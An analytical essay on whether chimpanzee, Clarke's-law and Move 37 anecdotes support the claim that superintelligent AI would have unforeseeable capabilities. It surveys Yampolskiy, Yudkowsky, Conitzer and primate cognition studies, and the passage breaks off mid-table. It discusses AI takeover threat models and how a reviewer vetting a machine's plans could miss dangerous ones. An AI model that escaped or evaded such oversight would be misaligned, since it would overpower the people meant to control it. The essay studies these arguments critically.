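# Chimpanzees and guns, Clarke's third law and Move 37 as arguments about capabilities humans cannot imagine

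## The three anecdotes and the argument they serve

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could overpower humanity are often asked how it would do that. A common answer is that it would use a method no human can imagine, and people usually illustrate this with one of three anecdotes. The first is that chimpanzees have no notion of a gun. The second is the "third law" of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, which says roughly that advanced technology looks like magic to anyone who has never encountered it. The third is Move 37, a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in 2016 and that experts at first took for a mistake.

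A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. AlphaGo was not one, because it could only play Go. The dispute is over what *capabilities* a superintelligence would have. A capability is something an agent can reliably bring about, by whatever means. For example, killing an animal from across a valley is a capability, and a rifle is one means to it.

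In April 2026 Konstantin Kisin, a host of the podcast Triggernometry, asked Roman Yampolskiy how AI would destroy humanity. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who believes that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he replied that Kisin was actually asking how Yampolskiy would do it. He said he had plenty of ideas, but a superintelligent system would do something else, since it could come up with new weapons, new physics and new poisons. Squirrels, he said, "don't know about guns, they don't know about traps", and so have no concept of how humans could kill them all. He argued that people are in the same position when they try to say what a superintelligence would do.

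Two years earlier, he had given much the same reply to Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he mentioned the standard candidates (nanotechnology, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons) but set them aside because a superintelligence would find something completely new. Fridman objected that there must be only so many ways to kill everybody, and suggested that people could think them through and defend against them. Yampolskiy answered that the options are limited only "by how imaginative we are". Squirrels plotting against humans, he said, would also have a list of methods, but it would include nothing that humans can come up with.

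Sceptics ask Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), several versions of the same question. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list some that the printed chapter addresses: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, and whether the two are imagining impossible technology. Their best guess, which appears in Transformer's *Book Review*, is that an AI would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", as guns were to the Aztecs.

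None of these replies contains a worked example because, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out, humans cannot give examples of options that humans could not have dreamed of. He therefore uses an analogy, asking how ants might have gone about aligning humans with the interests of ants. An analogy has a *source*, the familiar case one reasons from, and a *target*, the unfamiliar case one reasons to. Conitzer's source is the relation between ants and humans, and his target is the relation between humans and a superintelligent AI. The three anecdotes have the same target but different sources.

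### The chimpanzee and its relatives

The chimpanzee story is roughly that a chimpanzee meets a hunter who is holding a sort of stick. The chimpanzee knows about teeth, muscle and numbers, and the hunter is weaker by all of those measures. Nothing the chimpanzee has seen would lead it to expect that the stick can kill it from across a clearing. If a troop of chimpanzees could list the dangers that humans pose, guns would not be on the list.

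The best-known version of the chimpanzee anecdote, Tim Urban's, has no gun. In 2015, he wrote on his blog Wait But Why that a chimpanzee can become familiar with humans and with skyscrapers but will never understand that humans built the skyscraper. To the chimpanzee, anything so large is part of nature. Urban attributes this to a kind of thinking that chimpanzees lack, not to speed. He writes that even if a chimpanzee's brain ran thousands of times faster, it could not in a decade use a set of tools to assemble an intricate model that a person would finish in a few hours. He argues that a small difference in the quality of thinking produces this gulf. He then imagines a machine two steps above humans on a staircase of intelligence and concludes that "there is no way to know what ASI [artificial superintelligence] will do".

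The comparison with animals was already in use more than twenty years before that. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, discusses the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. This machine would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it would design even better machines. Good thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did not expect it to be docile. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits ...".

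That sentence, the one people remember, is about control. Vinge discusses the limits of imagination elsewhere in the paper. He describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and reports that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. When he asks what would happen a month or two afterwards, he admits that he has only analogies, and offers the rise of humankind. Like Urban after him, he separates speed from quality, but his example is a dog rather than a chimpanzee. He asks whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight.

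The gun example comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*, which MIRI publishes on its website. The essay includes a parable set five million years ago, when animals are locked in an arms race of claws, shells, horns and venoms, and no species has an ultimate weapon or any prospect of one. An observer of the period argues that the "Squishy Things", the ancestors of humans, are harmless because they have no armour, claws or venom. Their bodies cannot excrete the steel they would need to cut stone or generate enough heat to melt metal, and their fingers are far too big to take hold of DNA. Even if evolution could give them such abilities, he says, it would need thousands of millennia, so they will certainly not be flying across continents for another ten million years. The observer is right about their bodies and the slowness of evolution, but he overlooks tools and the minds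 that make them. Yudkowsky then asks his reader to explain again why an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet until a human programmer built it a robot body.

Yudkowsky complains that people tell him intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", and ask where an AI would get money, as if the first humans had found dollar bills fluttering down from the sky. Human intelligence produced both guns and money, so he does not accept them as fixed obstacles to intelligence. He thinks people make this mistake because they picture intelligence as book-learning, like that of a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, rather than comparing humans with all other living things.

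However, the essay does not describe an animal failing to imagine a gun, and Vinge's sentence about chimpanzees does not mention guns. It is unclear who first combined chimpanzees and guns. Similar comparisons use different animals and weapons. In Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), lions would have found nuclear weapons a silly idea, while Yampolskiy uses squirrels in his comparison. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI compared humans to ants and spoke of technologies "that we would have a hard time imagining now", which made the host think of people with swords facing people with guns.

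The closest match to the chimpanzee version is *A short story about differing intelligence levels*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Aliens lend a group of chimpanzees great intelligence for one generation, along with a machine for designing new species, and the chimpanzees debate whether to create humans, who might work out how to grow food. One chimpanzee, Robert, worries that humans might make a weapon that combines the force of a stick with the precision of a thrown rock, which is a fairly accurate guess. He also worries that they might find a way of killing "that we can't even imagine". His friend George proposes making humans too weak to climb trees, and thinks this solves the problem. The chimpanzees create humans, who eventually kill chimpanzees with superior weapons.

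Joseph Carlsmith uses chimpanzees in a more modest argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He suggests that chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, and that humans should likewise be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. This argument requires only that the more intelligent party might end up with the power. The gun anecdote adds the claim that the weaker party could not have worked out beforehand how it would lose.

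### Magic and Move 37

Clarke's third law is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." In arguments about AI, it usually appears as a story about a visitor from the past. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban imagines bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present and showing him cars, aircraft, a space station and a phone capable of "sorcery" such as a map with a dot marking his location. Urban thinks the shock would kill him, and half-jokingly proposes measuring progress in "Die Progress Units", the length of time a person would have to travel forward to die of shock. On his blog, he makes the visitor a hunter-gatherer, to whom modern comfort would seem "fictional magic", and asks readers to be humble enough to admit that an equally inconceivable change could lie ahead.

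Yudkowsky reverses the direction of the visit. On the podcast Modern Wisdom in 2025, he imagined people in 1825 discussing a portal that is about to open from 2025. In quotations that an AI tool extracted from the transcript, posted under *Foyle's Shortform*, they reassure one another that their soldiers are brave and that not many enemies could fit through. Then a tank rolls out. Both versions are meant to teach the listener not to rule something out just because it sounds like magic.

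Move 37 is the only one of the three anecdotes that involves a machine. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was one that hardly any professional would have considered. Expert commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. People who retell the story emphasise how favourable the conditions were for the humans, since the rules of Go are fixed and public, the whole board is visible, and professionals spend their lives studying the game. They argue that if experts can mistake a winning move for a blunder under these conditions, nobody should expect to recognise a superintelligence's moves in the wider world, which has no board or agreed rules.

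### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning behind all three is this:

1. A less able observer failed to foresee a capability of a more able agent.
2. We stand to a superintelligence as that observer stood to that agent.
3. So a superintelligence will have capabilities that we cannot foresee.
4. So our failure to name one of these capabilities is no evidence against it.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises, and the other steps are supposed to follow from them. Step 1 describes the source of the analogy, which is different in each anecdote.

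| Anecdote | Less able observer | More able agent | What the observer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and guns | A chimpanzee | Humans | That a held object can kill at a distance |
| Clarke's third law | A person from an earlier age | A later society | Phones, aircraft, tanks |
| Move 37 | Professional Go players | AlphaGo | The strength of a move |

The second premise extends the reasoning from the anecdotes to AI. The premise is that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees, and that what AI does will be as inscrutable to us as science and politics are to chimpanzees. Vinding (2020) states it most clearly, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, but does so in order to reject it.

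Each anecdote is an instance of the first premise, but people use them to support different premises. The chimpanzee mainly supports the second. It shows how wide a gap between two minds can be, and Urban remarks that a small difference in intelligence was enough to open it. His remark is meant to make a second gap of the same size, with humans on the lower side, seem likely. Clarke's law supports the first premise, particularly for human observers. A listener who does not see how a chimpanzee's ignorance is relevant to him may find George Washington's harder to dismiss. Move 37 also supports the second premise, because in one narrow field a machine has already put the best humans alive in the observer's position.

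Step 4 matters most in an actual debate, because it is the claim that the sceptic's original question was the wrong one to ask. In his FAQ, for example, Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it. He concedes that this sounds silly to him, but adds that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. He returns to the lions when he considers whether enough security precautions could contain such a system, this time to cast doubt on any list of precautions a human might draw up. Yudkowsky's essay states the principle without any animals. He writes that "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory", since ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about the person who is ignorant.

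People who make this argument mean different things by "cannot foresee". Yampolskiy told Kisin's co-host, Francis Foster, that he could not say what a smarter system would do, and compared this to chess, where he knows that a better player will beat him but not with which moves. He made a stronger claim to Fridman, that people might not even recognise the superintelligence's method as a possible way to reach its goal. Urban goes further still, claiming that we would not understand what the machine had done even if it tried to explain it to us.

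## Unpredicted, unimagined and unintelligible capabilities

In conversation, people tend to say "we cannot imagine it" for three arguments that differ greatly in strength: Yampolskiy's comparison with chess, his warning that people might not recognise a winning method, and Urban's claim that no explanation would help. Three questions distinguish them.

- Could anyone have foreseen the instance? If a householder locks the doors and a burglar comes in through the skylight, the burglary is *unpredicted*. It is of a known kind, though nobody foresaw that particular case.
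- Had anyone conceived of the kind? A capability is *unimagined* if it was not among the options anyone had thought of, but people can understand it once somebody shows it to them and explains it.
- Could people understand it once somebody explained it? If a patient explanation and unlimited time would not be enough, it is *unintelligible*.

Whatever is unintelligible to people is also unimagined, because they could hardly have thought of something they cannot understand even when told. Whatever is unimagined is also unpredicted. The reverse does not hold; for example, a machine could repeatedly surprise its makers while doing only familiar kinds of things.

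In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson study a closely related problem that they call limited awareness. They define a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This deliberately broad definition covers someone choosing a career who momentarily forgets to consider her health, as well as the early industrialists, who could not have considered a global greenhouse effect because it was beyond the science of their day. The difference may hardly matter to someone making a decision, since the possibility is missing from her deliberations either way. It matters a good deal in an argument about superintelligence, because the woman choosing a career needs only a reminder, while the industrialists would have needed lessons in physics. Steele and Stefánsson add that humanity may never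 become aware of some possibilities. This is a weaker claim than that those possibilities are unintelligible, since people might be able to understand an idea that nobody ever thinks of.

They also point out that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, but not which ones. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar logical argument. In Richard McDonough's summary, nobody can predict the growth of human knowledge, because that would roughly mean knowing something before coming to know it. This reasoning does not depend on a difference in intelligence, so it also applies to people in 1800 thinking about 1900. Nor can anyone name a capability they have not imagined, because naming it requires imagining it.

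### Predicting a better player

*Vingean unpredictability* means being unable to predict a smarter agent's exact choices because doing so would take equal skill. It is named after Vinge, who ran into the problem as a writer. He never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that said "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

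The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose you could predict, from any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
2. You could then sit down at a board and play those moves yourself.
3. You would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. You do not play that well, so you cannot predict its moves.

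*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, adds the condition that the game must be too complicated for perfect play. The fourth step fails in tic-tac-toe because an ordinary person can already play as well as any machine.

A reader's comment under the article objects that Deep Blue is a program, so a person with enough paper could predict every move by doing its calculations by hand. The commenter concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, so the argument still holds for anyone who has to predict a move before the game is over. But the objection shows that the person at the board is limited by time and computation, and someone who can't predict a move for that reason may or may not understand it afterwards.

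You can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion article, shows this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea, you give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. For any single move, your expectations about the two players are identical, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You can hold both beliefs because you cannot work out where all the possible sequences of moves lead.

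When RandomBlue makes a strange move, you conclude that its random selection produced a bad one, whereas when Deep Blue does, you conclude that the move is probably better than you had realised. A spectator who already trusted AlphaGo might have concluded the same about Move 37.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the chess engine Stockfish 17 on their book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Nobody who plays Stockfish can predict its next move, even though anyone can predict that it will win. They expect that the smarter an AI acting in the world is, the harder its actions will be to predict and the easier it will be to predict that it will achieve its goals.

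Chess makes this look easier than it is, because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win, while people may not know what a superintelligence is trying to do. *Vingean uncertainty* gives a partial answer, using the example of a huge alien machine. Someone who found it could guess that its metal pipes were made of something hard so that they would keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for. The article explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

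In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the reasoning about Deep Blue into a general proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

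This rules out only predicting every decision. Someone who predicted nine out of ten correctly would not be a counterexample, and Yampolskiy says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. The full title of the paper's 2020 journal version refers to the impossibility of "accurately predicting all actions of a smarter agent".

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that anyone who can predict a decision is clever enough to have made it. That is true of someone who works the decision out from scratch, but people can predict in other ways. If a superintelligence truthfully announced its plans, people could predict its actions without being able to devise the plans themselves.

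The proof would work just as well if a superintelligence only ever used methods that people had already listed, which is a bigger problem for anyone using it to argue about unknown capabilities. A general who chooses among ten well-known plans of attack can still be unpredictable. The proof therefore supports what Yampolskiy told Foster, that he cannot name a better player's moves, but not what he told Fridman, that people might fail to recognise the method at all.

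The same paper cites people who thought some predictions were possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that no useful predictions were possible, and suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe, but that people can make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

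Nielsen's suggestion is a good one because physical limits apply to every agent. AI Impacts, a research organisation, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces. Nobody can measure the ball's starting position to within less than the size of an atom, so even a superintelligence could not predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

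A standard reply to claims that something is physically impossible appears in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), where imaginary "speculators" answer that anything can look impossible to someone "800 IQ points too dumb" to see how to do it. They add that a chimpanzee up a tree could never predict ladders or helicopters. But a ladder breaks no law of physics, and the chimpanzee was not relying on such a law. The speculators' reply is fair when someone says only that they can't see how to do something, but it is much weaker against someone who has worked out how quickly errors in predicting a pinball's path grow.

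### Cognitive uncontainability and the air conditioner

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses a broader term. He calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do.

Vingean unpredictability is the classic way this happens, but Yudkowsky thinks there are others. A system could be less competent than a person overall and still search among options that people find hard to explore. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way. In an old example that *rich domain* mentions, an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, designed a clock circuit that used transistors to form a radio. The engineers did not expect this, but nobody would conclude that the algorithm was smarter than they were.

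Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain one considers. A powerful chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, because the novice cannot think of everything it might do there. The novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it will not knock over the board. Tic-tac-toe is so small a domain that a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, even against a perfect player. Yudkowsky complicates his own example by supposing that the tic-tac-toe machine could use some of its transistors as a radio, get onto the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. In that case, its options would always have included far more than tic-tac-toe moves.

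The article *rich domain* calls a domain *rich* if it has too many irregular options for us to search for all the best strategies, and if our knowledge of how it works does not easily let us rule things out. It lists a spectrum from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games, through tic-tac-toe in the real world, to the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole. Tic-tac-toe appears both below and above Go, and the two versions differ only in whether the players have bodies and surroundings.

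*real is rich* gives a similar list for a real game of chess. A player might bribe the opponent with candy, drug them, switch the pieces while they are looking away, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated. The article proposes giving almost every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. The exception is a machine that can do nothing more complicated than report what can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. The one-in-three figure is a working assumption that is not based on a calculation.

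But drugging one's opponent is hardly an unimagined strategy, since someone had to think of it to put it on the list. A novice who overlooks it has just defined the game too narrowly. Most of the list consists of such familiar tricks, so moving from the board to the real world mainly adds unpredicted options. Any unimagined option would have to come under the list's last entry, which is to achieve whatever winning was for "via some entirely different path".

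Yudkowsky's *strong* cognitive uncontainability concerns such options. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we do not know to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. In his example, somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool their house might well understand bringing cool water from the river and running it over nearby surfaces. But they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a clever solution unless somebody ran the machine or explained how it worked.

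An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes colder than the room, so it absorbs heat from the air inside before the cycle repeats. *Strong uncontainability* moves the example to the 10th century and lists what an observer would not know, including the relation between pressure and temperature and the fact that electricity can power a compressor's motor. An observer as clever as anyone alive today could imagine the exact blueprint and still have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

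The air conditioner was unimagined in the 11th century as well as unpredicted, because nobody had thought of cooling a house by compressing a gas. People then could still have understood it, although some of Yudkowsky's wording suggests otherwise. He writes of options that we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance", but his 11th-century reader gets neither a lesson nor a demonstration. A working machine would soon show that the design cools a house, and some physics would show why. *strong uncontainability* points out that people in the 11th century belonged to the same species as people today, and it defines the term by strategies whose merits an observer would miss "without being told further background facts". The condition is therefore weaker than the word "strong" suggests.

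Anyone who had to approve a machine's plans in advance would still face a serious problem. A reviewer looking for dangerous plans could approve one that looked pointless, just as the 11th-century reader would ignore the sketch. Teaching the reviewer the missing physics would help, but that would have to happen before the machine acted, and the machine might be the only source of that knowledge.

*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides of whether a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable to people now. One argument that it would be is that human psychology is complicated and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people, so there are probably more to find. Another is that people in the 10th century could not contain the 20th, and there is no obvious reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

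On the other side, chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to expect that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The article also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe seems to have room for so many. Their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that nobody can do it.

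The historical argument is strongest in fields that people understand poorly. The air conditioner would have baffled people in the 10th century because it relies on physical laws they did not know. This gives much more reason to expect surprises in psychology than in the chemistry of lead, which people understand far better.

The same article leaves open the harder question of whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, "as with a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner". An 11th-century adult could have learned about the air conditioner. A capability that is unimagined for one observer can be unintelligible to another, so it makes no sense to call a capability unintelligible without saying to whom.

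The article also does not count simulating a mind that understands something as passing the test. With enough paper, a person could carry out the simulation by following mechanical rules, like the reader who proposed working through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but would not understand the thing as a result.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises a possibility close to this, that AI may one day produce "mathematics we can verify but scarcely comprehend". A reader can check that every line of a proof follows from the lines before it without seeing why the theorem is true. But "scarcely" leaves room for some comprehension, and if a patient mathematician could eventually understand the proof, it was unimagined rather than unintelligible.

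### Ants and anteater farms

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers options that people could not grasp at all. He develops his comparison with ants through imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with their interests, so that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. But they never study disease, and when the ants start dying in large numbers, they have no idea what to do.

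The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. So they farm anteaters on a significant fraction of the land and drop each one next to a colony so that they can enjoy spearing it. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans. Conitzer writes that if the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all. But the ants could not have anticipated it, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because an ant cannot understand the concept of an anteater farm.

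Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns every available resource into paperclips. People who hear that story feel they could have seen it coming. He suggests that with a real superintelligence, we may "never know, or even be able to know, what hit us".

Unintelligible options can also be good, and the later memoirs show what the ants lose by forbidding them. In one, the humans may study anything but may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They identify a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which long ago gave up asking the ants, tries to decide what they would want if they could understand what humans understand. It concludes, amid some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at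 close to the speed of light.

Conitzer does not claim that the analogy is exact. Ants and humans both evolved, whereas people would have built the AI, and real ants could never have aligned anybody. For most of the chapter, he assumes that a superintelligence would be to us roughly as we are to ants. One alternative he considers is that there is "not much further to go". AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts this. The memoirs describe what it would be like to live alongside unintelligible capabilities, but they cannot settle whether anything is in fact unintelligible to humans.

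Conitzer turned to ants because he could give no direct example of a capability that is unintelligible to humans, and anyone else would have the same difficulty. People can see that a chess engine is unpredictable by playing against one. The air conditioner is a kind of technology that people in the 11th century failed to imagine, and we can explain it because we now know the physics they lacked. But describing an unintelligible capability well enough to serve as an example would mean understanding it. At best, somebody might one day point to something that plainly works but that nobody has managed to understand, such as a verified proof, and even then people might not have tried for long enough.

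The debate keeps returning to animals because humans cannot give an example of a capability that is unintelligible to humans. Any illustration must use an observer less able than a human, so the argument depends on the premise that we stand to a superintelligence as that observer stands to us. The lack of a human example is not evidence for or against this premise, since there would be none whether or not the premise were true.

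| Case | Observer | Foresaw the instance? | Had conceived of the kind? | Could understand an explanation? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine's move | A human opponent | No | Yes | Yes | Unpredicted |
| An air conditioner | An 11th-century reader | No | No | Yes | Unimagined |
| An anteater farm | An ant | No | No | No | Unintelligible |

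## Chimpanzees and guns: where the human advantage comes from

Chimpanzees make a better analogy than ants because psychologists have tested them since the early 1900s and field workers have followed them in the wild since the 1960s. Everyone agrees that a chimpanzee would fail to foresee a rifle, but people disagree about why. Those who tell the story usually assume that the chimpanzee fails because its mind is weaker than a human's, as Urban does when he attributes the gap to the quality of human thinking. If it fails for another reason, such as having had nobody to learn from, the story gives much less reason to expect surprises from a more intelligent machine.

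### Chimpanzees with spears

Chimpanzees at Fongoli, a savannah site in Senegal, hunt with weapons they make. Jill Pruetz and Paco Bertolani documented 22 cases between March 2005 and July 2006, according to Iowa State University's *ISU anthropologist's study is first to report chimps hunting with tools*. The prey were bush babies, small primates that sleep by day in hollow trunks and branches. A chimpanzee would stab a branch into the hollow, sometimes after sharpening the end with its teeth. Pruetz and Bertolani called their report the first account of nonhumans habitually using tools to hunt vertebrates (*Savanna Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes verus, Hunt with Tools*, 2007). Most attempts failed, and Science News Explores' *Chimpanzee hunting tools* describes only one in which the observers saw a chimpanzee catch a bush baby.

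*New evidence on the tool-assisted hunting exhibited by chimpanzees* (Pruetz, Bertolani and colleagues, 2015) reports 308 tool-assisted hunts over ten years by 35 individuals, almost every member of the group over the age of two. Only 7.5 per cent of the hunts succeeded. Adults succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, while infants and juveniles never caught anything. Fongoli is still the only place where nonhumans are known to regularly hunt vertebrates with tools. At Mahale in Tanzania, observers have recorded only a handful of cases in more than 50 years.

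A chimpanzee from Fongoli that met a hunter would have some idea that a stick can be a weapon. The idea of a weapon that works at a distance is not wholly foreign to chimpanzees either. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) mentions captive ones that hoard stones to throw. When Robert, in the LessWrong story, imagines a cross between a stick and a thrown rock, he is combining two things that real chimpanzees use, though it is unclear whether a real chimpanzee could combine them in its head.

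### What apes can imagine and work out

The best evidence that an ape can think about something that is not there comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who could follow spoken English and communicated with lexigrams, symbols that stand for words. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* describes the experiments, which appeared in February 2026, about a year after his death. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that was still supposed to hold juice 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although nobody rewarded him or told him whether he was correct.

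To check whether Kanzi simply believed that there was juice in the cup, the experimenters offered him a choice between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. He chose the real one 77.8 per cent of the time. A third experiment used an imaginary grape and gave nearly the same result as the first. Bastos and Krupenye, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, connect these results to the ability to consider hypothetical situations and possible futures.

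This is a small piece of evidence from a single animal with a very unusual education. Kanzi followed a pretence that a human had set up, whereas two-year-old children routinely start their own, as the Harvard psychologist Paul Harris pointed out to Live Science. Kanzi also already knew what juice was. Keeping track of a familiar thing that somebody else asks you to imagine is very different from conceiving of an unfamiliar one.

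Chimpanzees also have some awareness of what they don't know. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which hid food, and then offered to swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted the swap more often when they had not seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, they changed their choice accordingly.

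Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested how chimpanzees respond to conflicting clues. An experimenter gave a chimpanzee a strong or weak clue that one box held food, then a clue of a different strength about a second box. A clue could be the rattle of a shaken box or a direct look inside (University of St Andrews, *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, 2025). The chimpanzees switched boxes when the second clue was stronger and stayed with the first box when it was weaker. In the last and most complicated experiment, which ScienceAlert describes, the chimpanzees learned that a clue had misled them, because the rattle came from a rock or the apple was only a picture. They then became more willing to abandon the box that clue had pointed to.

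A chimpanzee that survived seeing a rifle fired would therefore have a decent chance of learning that the rifle was dangerous. But this kind of learning depends on evidence, which in the anecdote comes too late to help the chimpanzee.

Chimpanzees also seem to neglect a partner's disagreement as evidence that they might be wrong. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of research on how primates monitor their own thinking, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and children picked the larger of two rewards and then saw the rewards through lenses that changed their apparent size. The chimpanzees and the five-year-olds both looked again before making a final choice. But when the conflict came from a partner who pointed to the other reward, only the children looked again.

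### The chimpanzee with the remarkable memory

People who doubt that humans are simply cleverer than chimpanzees often bring up Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Japan. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on a test in which five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. Ayumu touched the squares in the correct numerical order about 79 per cent of the time. None of the nine humans who tried it came close. In Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, Sally Boysen of Ohio State University suggests that knowing how to count may slow people down.

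A simpler explanation is that Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the humans had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice and found that they matched Ayumu. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, which corrects his earlier post praising Ayumu, adds that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who beat Ayumu. He also cites a 2022 review that put chimpanzees' working memory, the amount they can hold in mind at once, at about the level of a four- or five-year-old child.

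Ayumu is still quick. In 2023, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reported a test in which he and another chimpanzee, Cleo, took about 700 milliseconds to respond to both one-digit and two-digit numerals, while humans took about 1,000 for one digit and 1,500 for two. But these humans were beginners, which was also a weakness of the original comparison.

The correction has been slow to spread. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter summarising the anthropologist Joseph Henrich lists working memory among the ways chimpanzees surpass people. The commenter argues that culture, not "raw" problem-solving, separates the two species. That may be right, but Ayumu's case does not support it.

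### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

A much larger comparison better supports the cultural explanation. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

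Herrmann and colleagues wanted to decide between two explanations of human abilities. If humans have more general intelligence, such as better memory and faster learning, children should outdo apes at everything. If humans have a special talent for learning from one another, at some age children should be no better than apes with physical objects but already far better with people. The researchers chose children who could talk but were years away from reading or school.

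| Percentage of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
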